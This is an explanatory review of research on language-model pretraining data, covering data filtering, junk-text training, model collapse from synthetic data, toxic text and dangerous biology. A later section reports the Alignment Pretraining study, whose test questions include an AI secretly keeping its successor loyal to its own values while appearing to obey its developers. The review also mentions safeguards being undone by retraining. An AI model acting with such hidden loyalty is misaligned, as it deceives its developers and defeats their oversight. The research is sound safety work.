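Li and colleagues found that small training runs predicted quite well which corpora would work best in larger ones. This need not contradict the previous point, because they gave larger runs more web text to choose from, always about 57 times the number of training tokens. At every size, a developer could therefore discard 98% of the text without having to repeat any.

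Developers have the same web however large their budget is, so a small experiment may favour a filter that is too strict for the full run. The K2 Team chose its data mix by predicting benchmark scores at full scale instead of relying on small experiments, which led to a mix with a lot of web text.

### Do large models need filtering at all?

Mohri and colleagues argue that, with enough computing power, it is best not to filter at all. They took a random sample of 670 million tokens from the archive and trained models for many passes on either the whole sample or one of the five filtered versions. They measured the models' loss on three cleaner collections, including FineWeb-Edu.

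A model with 15 million parameters did better when trained on the filtered text in nearly every case, however long it trained. Models with 330 million parameters or more eventually did best when trained on the unfiltered text. This must be partly because the filtered versions were tiny. The strictest contained only about 14 million tokens, so a long run repeated it hundreds of times.

But scarcity isn't the whole explanation. Mohri and colleagues added junk to the sample, either made-up words of random letters or extra web documents with their words shuffled. Both kinds made the smallest model worse. The made-up words harmed the 330-million-parameter model much less, and after about 11 billion tokens of training it did better with the shuffled documents than without them, even when there was twice as much shuffled text as real text.

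Shuffled text still contains some information. If the words of "The capital of France is Paris" are in the wrong order, a model can learn that "France" and "Paris" go together. Mohri and colleagues suggest that a large model has room to process such text separately from normal writing, while in a small model the two interfere. They also cite Allen-Zhu and Li, who studied storage using invented biographies and found that junk can greatly reduce the number of facts a model stores.

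False text that looks like good text poses a different problem, because a model that often reads "The capital of France is Copenhagen" is likely to learn it. To see how common such text is, Mohri and colleagues searched the archive for documents related to test questions in four subjects, and had a language model classify them. Documents that supported the right answer outnumbered those that contradicted it by more than ten to one, though the check was small and most of the documents did neither.

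The computation needed for unfiltered text to outperform filtered text rises steeply with the size of the collection. With a 1-billion-parameter model, unfiltered text outperformed RefinedWeb after about one pass through 670 million tokens, three passes through 2 billion, and ten through 10 billion. For the whole archive, Mohri and colleagues predict a threshold of about 10^30 operations. That is 2,000 times their estimate for the largest current training runs and ten times a forecast they cite for 2030.

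The prediction extrapolates from 10 billion tokens to 240 trillion, so it could be far off. It also compares unfiltered text only with RefinedWeb, and doesn't show when unfiltered text would beat a carefully mixed corpus. Mohri and colleagues expect filtering to remain important whenever computing power is limited, as it is for every developer today.

### The "brain rot" experiment

In *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025) took four already trained models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters and trained them further on only Twitter posts, rather than on the mixture of good and bad text in a normal corpus. The 2026 Conference on Language Modeling has accepted the study, according to Texas A&M.

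The posts came from a public collection covering 2021 to 2023. Xing and colleagues defined junk in two ways:

- **By engagement:** junk posts had fewer than 30 tokens and more than 500 likes, reposts, replies and quotes in total. The control posts had more than 100 tokens and no engagement at all.
- **By content:** GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, sorted posts into junk (such as clickbait, conspiracy theories and showing off) and high quality. Its choices agreed with those of three human annotators 76% of the time.

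Each set contained 1.22 million tokens. Each model trained for three passes on one set or on a mixture of junk and control posts, then had a short round of fine-tuning on 5,000 instruction-following examples. The next table gives the results for Llama 3 8B with junk chosen by engagement. In the last column, a higher score means the model followed harmful instructions more readily.

| Training posts | Science questions, with reasoning | Finding information in long texts | Safety risk |
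|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 77.2 | 93.9 | 61.4 |
| 0% junk | 72.1 | 89.7 | 68.0 |
| 20% junk | 71.2 | 89.7 | 68.6 |
| 50% junk | 69.3 | 80.0 | 89.0 |
| 80% junk | 64.1 | 79.0 | 90.6 |
| 100% junk | 57.2 | 71.0 | 88.8 |

The other models were less affected on the science questions. Qwen2.5 7B, for example, scored 83.5 after training only on junk and 88.0 after training only on control posts. Junk chosen by content also did less harm. Llama's science score fell to 67.7 when this junk made up all the posts, but was 77.6, slightly above the original model's, when it made up 80%.

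Many of the wrong answers came from skipped reasoning. The Llama model trained on engagement junk gave no reasoning in 75% of its wrong answers, even though the prompt asked it to think step by step. A model trained on short posts regardless of their popularity made fewer mistakes and gave no reasoning in 30% of them. Length alone therefore doesn't explain the effect. Repetition doesn't explain it either, because the junk posts included fewer duplicates than the control posts.

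Some of the harm was reversible. Xing and colleagues fine-tuned the junk-trained Llama model on 50,000 instruction examples, which contained almost five times as many tokens as the junk. This narrowed its gap with the original model from about 20 points to 17.3 on the science questions, and from about 23 points to 9 on the long texts. Further training on clean web text helped less. When GPT-4o mini repeatedly pointed out the model's mistakes, the model skipped its reasoning about as rarely as the original did. This suggests that some of the loss was a change of habit, although GPT-4o mini also supplied some of the missing reasoning.

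### How much of the harm came from the junk?

Further training on almost anything can damage a finished model, as experiments on catastrophic forgetting have shown. Xing and colleagues checked for this by training Llama on the same amount of ordinary web text from C4. Its score on the science questions fell from 77.2 to 66.6, about half the fall after training on junk. The safety score also worsened by about half as much. The type of training text clearly mattered for performance on long texts, where the model lost only 3.6 points after C4 but 22.9 after junk.

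Random posts also lowered the science score, to 66.8, and the long-text score, to 76.4. The long, unpopular control posts were therefore less harmful than typical Twitter posts, and some of the gap between junk and control reflects the choice of control.

The learning rate mattered even more than the choice of posts. At ten times the main experiment's learning rate, the model scored 40.3 on long texts after training on control posts and 11.6 after training on junk. At a tenth of the main experiment's rate, it scored 91.9 after control posts and 87.6 after junk. Training on control posts at the high rate did far more harm than training on junk at the low rate, though the model also learned less from the posts at the low rate.

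Some of the most striking results came from a single model, Llama, whose psychopathy score on a personality test rose from 2.2 to 75.7 after training on engagement junk. But the score also rose to 39.7 after training on control posts, and only to 29.4 when half the posts were junk. Qwen2.5 7B's score rose only from 0.5 to 1.1. A larger Llama model, with 70 billion parameters, lost 5 points on the science questions when answering without step-by-step reasoning, but the published comparison has no control group, so the extra training itself could have caused the loss.

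None of this looks like overload. Over three passes, the models processed about 3.7 million tokens, or one token for every four million used to pre-train Llama 3 8B. The damage came from ending training on a small, narrow dataset without mixing in any of the pre-training text to protect what the models already knew.

Xing and colleagues say they set out to study updates to a finished model, not pre-training from scratch, where other text would dilute the junk. Their results suggest that dilution helps, since Llama did about as well with 20% junk as with none. Experiments by Mohri and colleagues also suggest that large models can tolerate a lot of junk in pre-training. But those experiments mainly measured how well the models predicted text, not whether the models skipped their reasoning or followed harmful instructions. To find out whether viral posts cause those problems in pre-training,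 a developer would have to train matching models from scratch, with and without a realistic share of such posts.

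## Does training on machine-written text make models collapse?

Models get worse if each one trains only on text written by the one before, a problem researchers call model collapse. Keeping the human text and adding the machine-written (synthetic) text to it prevents the worst damage, though it may slow further improvement. Developers also deliberately include trillions of synthetic tokens in pre-training data, and the resulting models work.

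### How a copy of a copy loses variety

The simplest example uses a bell curve, or normal distribution, which is defined by its mean and variance (the average squared distance from the mean). One program fits a curve to the heights of n people. A second program, without access to the original heights, draws n made-up heights from the first curve and fits its own curve to them. A third program does the same with the second curve, and so on.

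The programs fit by maximum likelihood, choosing the curve that gives their data the highest probability. Language models train on the same principle. The fitted variance is then the average squared distance of the samples from their own mean. Samples lie slightly closer to their own mean than to the true one, so this variance is slightly too small on average:

expected new variance = (n − 1)/n × old variance

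With ten samples, each generation keeps 90% of the variance on average, and the losses compound.

| Generations | Variance left, n = 10 | n = 100 | n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 10 | 35% | 90% | 99% |
| 100 | 0.003% | 37% | 90% |
| 1,000 | practically none | 0.004% | 37% |

Dividing by n − 1 instead of n corrects this bias, so the expected variance stays the same across generations. But Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, proved that the variance still shrinks to zero with probability one. Each generation multiplies the variance by a random factor that averages one, but a rise of 10% followed by a fall of 10% leaves 99% of the original value. The variance therefore shrinks in nearly every chain, while in very rare chains it grows enough to keep the average constant. *A Probabilistic Perspective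 on Model Collapse* (2025) argues that what happens in a single chain matters more than the average, because a developer can afford only one.

Text loses rare words in a similar way. If a word has a probability of one in 1,000, a sample of 1,000 words has a 37% chance of missing it. A model that copies the frequencies in its sample then gives the word a probability of zero, and no later generation can recover it. Shumailov and colleagues call the loss of rare material early collapse, and the loss of nearly all variety late collapse.

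Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that in this simple process, the time until only one outcome is left grows with the sample size. With trillions of tokens per dataset, total collapse would take trillions of generations of models, although the rarest words could still disappear in the first generation.

### Nine generations of a language model

Shumailov and colleagues tested the idea on OPT-125m, a Meta model with 125 million parameters. They fine-tuned it on a collection of Wikipedia articles, which lowered its perplexity on other articles from 115 to 34. They then prompted the fine-tuned model with each 64-token block of its training text to generate the next 64 tokens. This produced a synthetic dataset of the same size, which they used to fine-tune the next model. They continued to the ninth generation and ran the whole experiment five times.

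When none of the original text was kept, perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points, which means the typical probability given to the correct token fell from about 2.9% to between 1.6% and 1.9%. When each generation's training data included a random 10% of the original data, performance fell only slightly. Those models also trained for ten passes instead of five, so the original data may not account for the whole difference.

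The ninth-generation model, given a passage about medieval church towers, wrote repetitively about jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails. Shumailov and colleagues added a penalty to discourage repetition, but this made the later models worse and doubled their perplexity.

Their use of beam search probably sped up the decline. Beam search looks for a continuation with a high overall probability instead of drawing each token at random. Zibakhsh Shabgahi, Aghazadeh and colleagues (2025), in *ForTIFAI*, note that such methods over-represent common text even if the model is perfect. The experiment also involved only fine-tuning a small model, and its first version discarded all earlier text at each generation.

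### Adding new text without deleting the old

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, objected to that last assumption. Older text stays on the web when companies train new models, so synthetic text accumulates alongside it.

They compared the two cases in linear regression, where each model supplies the training answers for the next. Write E for the first model's error and g for the generation:

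error when replacing the data = E × g

error when adding to the data = E × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/g²)

The sum in brackets never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. After ten generations, the error is ten times the original if each generation's data replaces the last, but only 1.55 times if the data accumulates. With accumulation, the newest batch makes up 1/g of the data by generation g, so its noise shifts the result by 1/g as much as it would with replacement and adds 1/g² as much to the squared error.

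Gerstgrasser and colleagues then trained language models with 9 million to 125 million parameters from scratch on 470 million tokens of simple children's stories. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the stories, so even the "real" data was synthetic. When each generation's output replaced the earlier data, the loss on held-back stories rose from one generation to the next, and an eighth-generation model produced the phrase "Grandma's possibilitant". When the output was added to the earlier data instead, the loss stayed level or fell.

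Accumulation also gives later models more training text, but this does not fully explain the result. When the researchers replaced the old text with an equally large, entirely synthetic dataset, the models still got worse, though more slowly. They also got worse faster when the generating model chose likely tokens more often, which supports the concern about beam search.

In a similar experiment with pictures of faces, the error still rose slowly when data accumulated, and the model stopped producing details such as glasses. Accumulating data also requires more computation with each round of training. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, the loss seems to level off if developers instead train on a fixed-size sample of the accumulated text, but nobody had proved that it must.

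### Can 1% of synthetic data stop a model improving?

Although the error is bounded, the regression became less accurate with ten times as much data. Its error rose to 1.55 times the original, whereas it would have fallen to about a tenth of the original if all ten batches had been real.

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024) studied this lost improvement in *Strong Model Collapse*. Suppose a garden really adds £30,000 to the price of a house, but a faulty model values it at £20,000. If that model supplies 10% of the prices in a training set, adding more houses in the same proportion averages out the random noise, but the regression estimate approaches £29,000 instead of £30,000.

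For a large number of examples n, their formula is roughly

excess error ≈ σ² × d/n + p² × c²

where σ² is the variance of the noise, d the number of features, p the synthetic share of the data, and c² the average squared difference between the faulty model's predictions and the true relationship. The first term shrinks as the dataset grows, but the second doesn't. The table uses 100 features, with σ² and c² both equal to 1, and includes a small extra term from the full formula.

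| Examples | Error, all real | Error, 1% synthetic | Error, 10% synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.0101 | 0.0103 | 0.0210 |
| 1 million | 0.0001 | 0.0002 | 0.0101 |
| 100 million | 0.000001 | 0.0001 | 0.0100 |

This is the source of the alarming claim that 1% synthetic data can cause collapse. In the 1% column, the error does stop falling, but only once it is tiny, and Dohmatob and colleagues would class synthetic data with c² = 1 as very low quality. Better synthetic data lowers the error at which this happens. Giving the synthetic examples less weight also lowers it, but with enough real data the best weight is close to zero, which amounts to discarding them.

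The theorem applies to human data as well as machine output, because Dohmatob and colleagues count any training data that differs from the test data as synthetic. A person who consistently overvalued gardens would have the same effect. Human web text presumably also sets a floor on the error for any test that it doesn't match.

Dohmatob and colleagues also trained small GPT-2 models on mixtures of children's stories and imitations written by another GPT-2 model. Even moderate amounts of imitation made the models improve more slowly with more training text. They expected the improvement to stop eventually, but these runs didn't establish that.

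### Eight meanings of "collapse"

Some of the dispute comes from differing definitions of model collapse. Schaeffer and colleagues found eight in 28 papers. Some require the error to grow without limit, while others count any increase. Others concern lost variety, the disappearance of rare examples or invented material. *A Tale of Tails* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024) treats collapse as a change in how quickly a model improves with more data.

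Researchers can therefore disagree about the same chart. In a 2023 experiment by Alemohammad and colleagues, the error of a model that generates faces doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. They called this collapse because the error had risen, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues called it evidence against collapse because the error had stopped rising.

In the bell curve example with the corrected variance, the expected distance between the latest curve and the true one grows without limit because the mean wanders a little in each generation. This growth can be mistaken for a consequence of lost variety. With 100 samples per generation, the mean's expected squared distance from its true value equals the original variance after 100 generations and keeps growing.

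Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that accumulating synthetic data won't make future models useless, but that models will lose some rare material, and nobody knows how much. Two of them also worked on *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, so they aren't neutral. Their distinction between general error and the loss of rare material is still useful, because a model's average loss can barely change while it gets worse at an uncommon dialect or subject.

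### Synthetic text made on purpose

Nearly half of the K2 Team's corpus, about 10 trillion tokens, is synthetic. According to *K2-Horizon*, the released data includes worked solutions to mathematics problems, programming tasks, dialogues, planning exercises, games and rewritten passages. In the team's own tests, the models perform well for their size. A large synthetic share therefore doesn't have to ruin a model, though these results alone don't show whether more web text would have worked better.

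Blind recycling gives the next model only part of what the previous one produced, while deliberate methods add information from elsewhere. When a model rewrites a web page, for example, it takes the subject and facts from the page and adds only new wording.

Checking can add even more. Suppose a model solves 30% of a set of programming problems, and a test program accepts every correct solution but also 5% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 attempts, it accepts 30 correct solutions and 3.5 wrong ones on average. The next model can learn from these accepted solutions, about 90% of which are right, compared with 30% of the first model's attempts. *Temperature, Not Knowledge* (2026) cites two studies from 2024 in which verifying or correcting synthetic data prevented collapse.

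Selection has its own risk, because answers to easy problems pass the test more often than answers to hard ones, and the selected data can end up with too few hard problems. The same paper cites work by Qiao and colleagues in which biased selection sped up collapse. In *Spend Wisely* (2025), models were trained repeatedly on their own filtered answers to mathematics problems. They improved at first and then got worse when every round used the same amount of data. Increasing the amount each round worked better, though very long fine-tuning still caused some decline.

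The source of the generating model's training data also matters. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) analyses networks of models that learn from one another. In its theory, a model trained entirely on synthetic data doesn't collapse if the generating model learned from stable sources. Collapse spreads from models that have no stable source, which suggests that the synthetic share of a corpus is a poor measure of risk by itself.

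*Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025), a Meta study that trained over 1,000 language models, provides the best controlled evidence on mixing machine-written and ordinary text. Training only on rephrased web text was no faster than training on ordinary web text. But with a large data budget, models trained on one-third rephrased text and two-thirds ordinary text reached the same loss five to ten times faster than models trained on ordinary text alone. The best share of rephrased text depended on model size and data budget, and settled at around 30%.

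The type of synthetic text also mattered. Models trained only on generated textbooks had notably higher loss on many kinds of text, especially with small data budgets. Generating the text with a model larger than about 8 billion parameters didn't reliably help. These results cover a single round of generation, so they don't show what would happen if each new model rephrased text for the next.

### Two remedies from 2026

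A study published in *Physical Review Letters* in May 2026 found that one real data point can prevent collapse, even among an unlimited amount of synthetic data. According to Live Science's *How can we prevent AI models from cannibalizing themselves*, the researchers worked with exponential families, a group of simple statistical models that includes the bell curve. Infobae's *Investigadores trabajan para evitar el acúmulo de alucinaciones de la IA* (2026) adds that giving the model a prior belief also prevents collapse, and that the researchers saw a similar effect in a simple type of neural network.

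The bell curve shows how this is possible. Suppose that each generation fits its curve to n synthetic heights and one new real height. The expected variance then settles at

2n/(3n + 1) × true variance

which is about two-thirds of the true variance, however large n is. A single real height has little influence on each fit, but the loss from resampling is equally small, so the two can balance. The real height does have to be a new one each time. If every generation reused the same height, the curve would shrink towards it.

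A model that avoids collapse in this sense can still be inaccurate. The mean of the curve would typically be off by more than half the true standard deviation. The result also doesn't mean that a language model needs only one human sentence, and the researchers had yet to test the idea on large neural networks.

The other remedy changes the loss function. *AI Could Degrade by Learning from Other AIs* (Parker, 2026) reports on a method published in *npj Artificial Intelligence* that lets models tolerate more than 2.3 times as much synthetic data before they collapse. The method and figure match those in *ForTIFAI*, an earlier preprint.

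Zibakhsh Shabgahi and colleagues noticed that a fine-tuned model gives higher probabilities to text it wrote than to unfamiliar text. Their method, truncated cross-entropy, therefore excludes any token the model already predicts with a probability above a threshold, such as 0.9. Training then concentrates on less predictable tokens, which helps preserve rare material.

They tested it by fine-tuning small Llama and Gemma models over six stages. At each stage, the latest model rewrote all the earlier data, and the researchers added new human text. The share of human text fell from 100% to about 15%. This is harsher than ordinary accumulation because no old human text survives in its original form. The method delayed collapse but did not rule it out. The threshold also has to be set carefully, because in a bell-curve version of the experiment, setting it too low could make the variance grow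 out of control.

### How much of the web is machine-written?

The figures people usually quote don't measure this. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in February 2024 that the company generated about 100 billion words a day. That would be 36.5 trillion words a year, more than the whole K2 corpus, but much of it presumably stayed in private conversations. *ForTIFAI* cites a 2022 projection from the research firm Gartner that most new training data could be machine-generated by 2030.

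Machine-written text is hard to count because it usually carries no label. Companies could build a hidden statistical pattern (a watermark) into their models' output, but few do, and it is hard to distinguish reliably from human writing without one. A count would also be a poor guide to quality, because a carefully checked machine translation and a page of automated spam would both be classed as synthetic.

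Developers have some protection against the growing share of machine-written text. The leading companies already hold large collections of older web text, as Schaeffer and colleagues point out, and can keep using them alongside anything new. But older text doesn't cover recent events, so developers still need a way to find reliable new pages.

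## What does harmful text in pre-training do to a model's behaviour?

The effect depends on the kind of harmful text. A model learns both to write abuse and to recognise it from toxic language. It learns facts from technical text about weapons, and it can learn from stories and articles about AI systems behaving badly to make similar choices when told that it is an AI. None of these kinds of text greatly reduced general ability in the main experiments. Later training can change a model's behaviour fairly easily, but it tends to hide dangerous facts instead of removing them, so the case for filtering is strongest for technical text that contains such facts.

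### Toxic language

A base model, meaning one that hasn't been fine-tuned, continues the text in its prompt, so one trained on a lot of abuse will write more of it. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) reported that filtering out toxic text made models produce less of it but also made them worse at identifying it, which matters if a model is to help moderate a website. Fine-tuning reduced the effects of filtering but didn't eliminate them.

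In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked whether a model that knows more about toxicity is easier to correct afterwards. They trained models with about 1 billion parameters on roughly 20 billion tokens of C4, a cleaned web corpus with almost no toxic text. They then added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for unrestricted discussion, in steps of 5% up to 25% of the data. They kept the amount of clean text the same so that no model would do worse from having less of it.

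Their reasoning starts from how a model represents text internally, as a long list of numbers that one can treat as a point in space. A concept such as toxicity often corresponds to a direction in that space. A model has more concepts than dimensions, though, so the directions overlap:

overlap of a concept = largest |cos(angle between its direction and any other concept's)|

With three concepts in two dimensions, the most even arrangement gives each an overlap of 0.5. But if one concept points at 0° and the others at 80° and 100°, the first has an overlap of 0.17, while the other two have 0.94.

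Overlap matters because developers can steer a finished model by shifting its internal numbers away from toxicity as it writes. If toxicity has an overlap of 0.94 with medical vocabulary, shifting these numbers 10 units along the toxicity direction also shifts them 9.4 units along the medical one, which could easily spoil an answer about medicine. With an overlap of 0.17, the medical shift is only 1.7 units.

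In a tiny model with four dimensions and 12 patterns to learn, patterns that were rare in the training data overlapped more with the rest, and adding examples of them sharply reduced the overlap. The evidence from the language models was more modest. Li and colleagues trained simple classifiers to detect toxicity from the output of each of the model's 384 attention heads, the parts that carry information between tokens. These classifiers were on average about one percentage point more accurate in the model trained with 25% 4chan text than in the clean model. But the 4chan model had more heads whose classifiers were unusually accurate, and steering uses only the best heads.

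The next table compares the clean model with the one trained on 10% 4chan text. Both models continued prompts from two sets, ToxiGen and Real Toxicity Prompts, and an automatic tool rated the toxicity of the continuations from 0 to 100.

| Model | Steering | Toxicity, ToxiGen | Toxicity, Real Toxicity Prompts | Loss on ordinary web text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | none | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
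| Clean | weak | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| Clean | medium | 28.3 | 20.4 | 2.72 |
| Clean | strong | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% 4chan | none | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| 10% 4chan | weak | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| 10% 4chan | medium | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| 10% 4chan | strong | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

Without steering, the 4chan model was clearly more toxic than the clean model, but with even weak steering applied to both, it was less toxic. Strong steering nearly eliminated toxicity on ToxiGen, but it also almost halved the probability the model typically gave the correct token, so few developers would want to use steering that strong.

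The advantage is less certain among models with about the same loss. On ToxiGen, the 4chan model with medium steering was far less toxic than the clean model with strong steering. On the other prompts, the two were about equal.

Training on pairs of better and worse answers also worked better on the 4chan model, lowering its ToxiGen score to 27.5, compared with 38.9 for the clean model. After ordinary fine-tuning, the scores were much closer, at 37.6 and 39.3. Li and colleagues also tried 200 attacks designed to force harmful answers. With strong steering, 38.5% succeeded against the 4chan model and 46% against the clean one, a difference that could be due to chance.

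Above 10% toxic text, the steered models became more toxic again, though they stayed less toxic than the clean model. C4 is unusually clean to begin with, so the experiment suggests that a corpus can contain too little toxic text for this purpose. It doesn't show that developers should add 4chan posts to an ordinary web crawl.

### Filtering or rewriting toxic text early

The argument for keeping toxic text holds only if somebody later corrects the model and the correction lasts. People who download an open model can leave out the steering, which would give them the most toxic model in the table. Li and colleagues cite studies in which later training only bypassed the parts of a model that produce toxic text, and further fine-tuning accidentally brought the behaviour back. They take this as a reason to give the model a clearer idea of toxicity, but it is also a reason to limit what the model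 learns in pre-training.

Developers can also rewrite harmful text instead of deleting it. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) includes a prompt that has a model rewrite a text as a conversation between a parent and a middle-school child. The parent has to keep the original ideas, rephrase anything harmful and immediately explain why it is sensitive. Every sentence must also be safe out of context. A model trained on the result would still learn about abuse and what is wrong with it, but would have fewer examples to imitate.

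Filtering alone has worked less well. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that *Safety Pretraining* models trained on filtered text and then fine-tuned for safety were sometimes easier to trick with certain prompts than unfiltered models given the same fine-tuning. In their own tests, O'Brien and colleagues found that versions of one of the filtered models didn't consistently resist harmful retraining better than unfiltered models.

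### Dangerous technical knowledge

O'Brien and colleagues got a much better result when they filtered out facts. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, with and without text related to biological weapons. Their filter began with a list of technical terms that a language model had extracted from scientific papers. They either removed any document with at least two of these terms or had a small classifier check it first. The list alone removed 8.4% of the documents in the main phase of pre-training. Even with the classifier, filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

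The researchers tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to weapons but not dangerous in itself. A model can get 46% of the original test right by always choosing the longest answer, so they removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In a harder version, they never showed the model the options together and instead checked which one it gave the highest probability.

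| Filter | Weapons-related biology, multiple choice | Weapons-related biology, harder version | General knowledge (MMLU) | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.1% |
| Word list throughout | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| Word list, with the classifier added for the last 50 billion tokens | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |

Guessing gives about 25%, so the filtered models showed almost no knowledge on the harder version of the test. Filtering hardly changed their general ability. One filtered model did slightly worse than the unfiltered model and the other did slightly better, probably because of normal variation between training runs.

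The main reason to filter harmful text out of pre-training data is that the model's ignorance of it lasts. O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a finished model's internal signals whenever a dangerous subject comes up. They then fine-tuned both kinds of model on ordinary Wikipedia text. The model protected by circuit breaking quickly regained its knowledge of weapons-related biology. Nothing in the new text taught that biology, so the model must still have contained the facts. The filtered models' scores didn't change.

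O'Brien and colleagues next tried to teach the filtered models the missing subject by training them on 305 million tokens of the papers the filter was meant to exclude. The models resisted learning it for up to 10,000 training steps, more than ten times as long as models with existing safeguards applied after pre-training. That is good by the standards of the field but not much in absolute terms, since somebody who can run 100 steps can usually run many more. They think finding the text would be harder, because the WMDP tests and papers cost over $200,000 to put together and truly dangerous material would take more expertise.

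Filtering doesn't stop a model from using facts given in its prompt. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and asked them with and without the abstract in the prompt. The filtered models did well with the abstract, because they could still read and reason about biology. A model that can search the web, or the person using it, could therefore supply the missing facts. Circuit breaking did stop models from using facts in the prompt, and it worked well with filtering, but no combination withstood both retraining and a prompt containing the relevant facts at the same time.

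Replacing the facts with false ones was less successful. O'Brien and colleagues had another model rewrite the papers with errors, some subtle and some obvious, and added the results to the last phase of pre-training. This slowed later retraining only slightly, and it often raised the filtered models' test scores. The researchers suspect that even incorrect biology made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better. The false documents also contradicted one another, so they may not have taught the models any particular false belief.

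*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar experiment at Anthropic, covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers trained pairs of models on filtered and unfiltered text, with the same number of examples in each. Filtering lowered accuracy on WMDP from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so the model lost 2.9 of its 8.7 points above chance, which Anthropic calls a 33% reduction. Scores on harmless tests didn't fall significantly, though the mathematics results varied with the strictness of the filter.

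That is a small effect, partly because the unfiltered model didn't know much to begin with. The experiment also shows how hard it is to choose a filter. The classifier that did best on sample documents needed too much compute to run on the whole corpus, so Chen and colleagues used it only to double-check documents flagged by a classifier that needed less. The resulting model did slightly *better* on the weapons questions than one trained without filtering. A language model had written the sample documents, and they were probably too unlike real web pages to be a good test.

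According to Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025), OpenAI says in the documentation for its open model that it filtered the pre-training data for harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge". Stella Biderman, who worked on *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune that companies are very secretive about such things, so it's hard to know how common or how thorough the filtering is.

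The main drawback of filtering is that it removes useful text along with the dangerous text. A word list can't separate a paper on vaccine design from one on making a virus more infectious, and researchers may need both. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company running its own model could keep the sensitive material in a separate database and give the model access to it only for trusted users.

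### Text about AI behaving badly

Pre-training data includes a good deal of writing about AI, such as science fiction about murderous computers and research papers on how an AI might deceive its developers. Some researchers worry that a model could learn from this writing how an AI is supposed to behave, and then behave that way. They call this self-fulfilling misalignment. A misaligned system acts against the intentions of the people who built it or use it.

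In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested the idea by training 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens and varying only the text about AI. One model got an ordinary web corpus. For another, they removed documents about AI, which made up 9.3% of the main corpus by their broad definition. Other models got the ordinary corpus plus about 1% extra text, in which AI systems faced difficult choices and chose either well or badly. Language models wrote this extra text as news articles, research papers, stories and lecture transcripts.

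Tice and colleagues measured behaviour with 4,174 questions, each offering two possible actions. In one question, the model has to design its own successor, and can make it either follow the developers' goals or secretly stay loyal to the model's own values while appearing to obey. The extra documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the questions. The researchers used the other 1,503 to test whether the effect spread to situations the documents didn't cover.

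They then fine-tuned every model on about 2 million conversations and afterwards trained it on pairs of better and worse answers. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action when told it was an AI.

| Text about AI in pre-training | Before fine-tuning, covered questions | Before, held-back questions | After, covered questions | After, held-back questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
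| Ordinary amount | 45% | 40% | 41% | 39% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% | 31% | 26% |
| Bad examples added throughout | 51% | 40% | 27% | 19% |
| Bad examples added at the very end | 74% | 68% | 48% | 43% |
| Good examples added throughout | 9% | 6% | 12% | 10% |
| Good examples added at the very end | 1% | 1% | 14% | 14% |

Text about AI clearly affected the models' behaviour, and adding good examples worked better than removing bad ones. Tice and colleagues point out that their good examples often show an AI considering the harmful option and rejecting it. Filtered text contains few such choices, so a model trained on it has few examples to draw on when it faces one.

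Timing also mattered. The models in the "very end" rows got only about 500 million tokens of examples, a tenth as many as those that got examples throughout, but before fine-tuning the late examples had the larger effect. A developer could therefore add good examples to an existing model without repeating its pre-training.

Surprisingly, after fine-tuning, the model whose training data included bad examples throughout was less misaligned than the one trained on ordinary text (third row). Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure may have made the bad behaviour easier for later training to target, as with the 4chan posts, but they don't have a firm explanation. When the bad examples came last, some of their effect remained after fine-tuning.

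### How bad is 45%?

The 45% score is close to the 50% that a model would get by choosing at random. A model that always picked the first option would also score 50%, because each question appeared with its options in both orders. Before fine-tuning, the model trained on ordinary text had the strongest tendency to choose by position. Its score may therefore reflect random or position-based choices as much as harmful behaviour learned from science fiction. The 74% score for bad examples added late in training is much harder to explain this way.

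The filter removed more than stories about evil machines. It removed any document that mentioned OpenAI or large language models, for example, and many that combined a word like "robot" with a word like "dangerous". The improvement from 45% to 31% could therefore come from removing those stories, technical articles or something else the filter caught.

Tice and colleagues also tried adding classic novels rewritten to include a kind AI companion, such as a version of *Huckleberry Finn*. These helped far less than the documents written to match the test. This may be partly because much of the text in a novel is plot and scenery, but the close match to the test may also have made the other documents look more effective than they would be in practice.

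A model trained by ordinary methods can do about as well without this particular set of good examples. Tice and colleagues tested OLMo 3 7B, a fully trained model of similar size, and it chose the misaligned action on 14% of the covered questions and 10% of the held-back ones. Its pre-training and fine-tuning were both different, so the comparison doesn't show which one accounts for its scores.

The models trained with added good examples also scored lower on general ability, averaging 45% to 47% across seven tests, compared with 49% for the model trained on ordinary text. On easy science questions, the score fell from 85% to 74% for the model given these examples throughout training. Each version was trained only once, so some of this difference could be chance.

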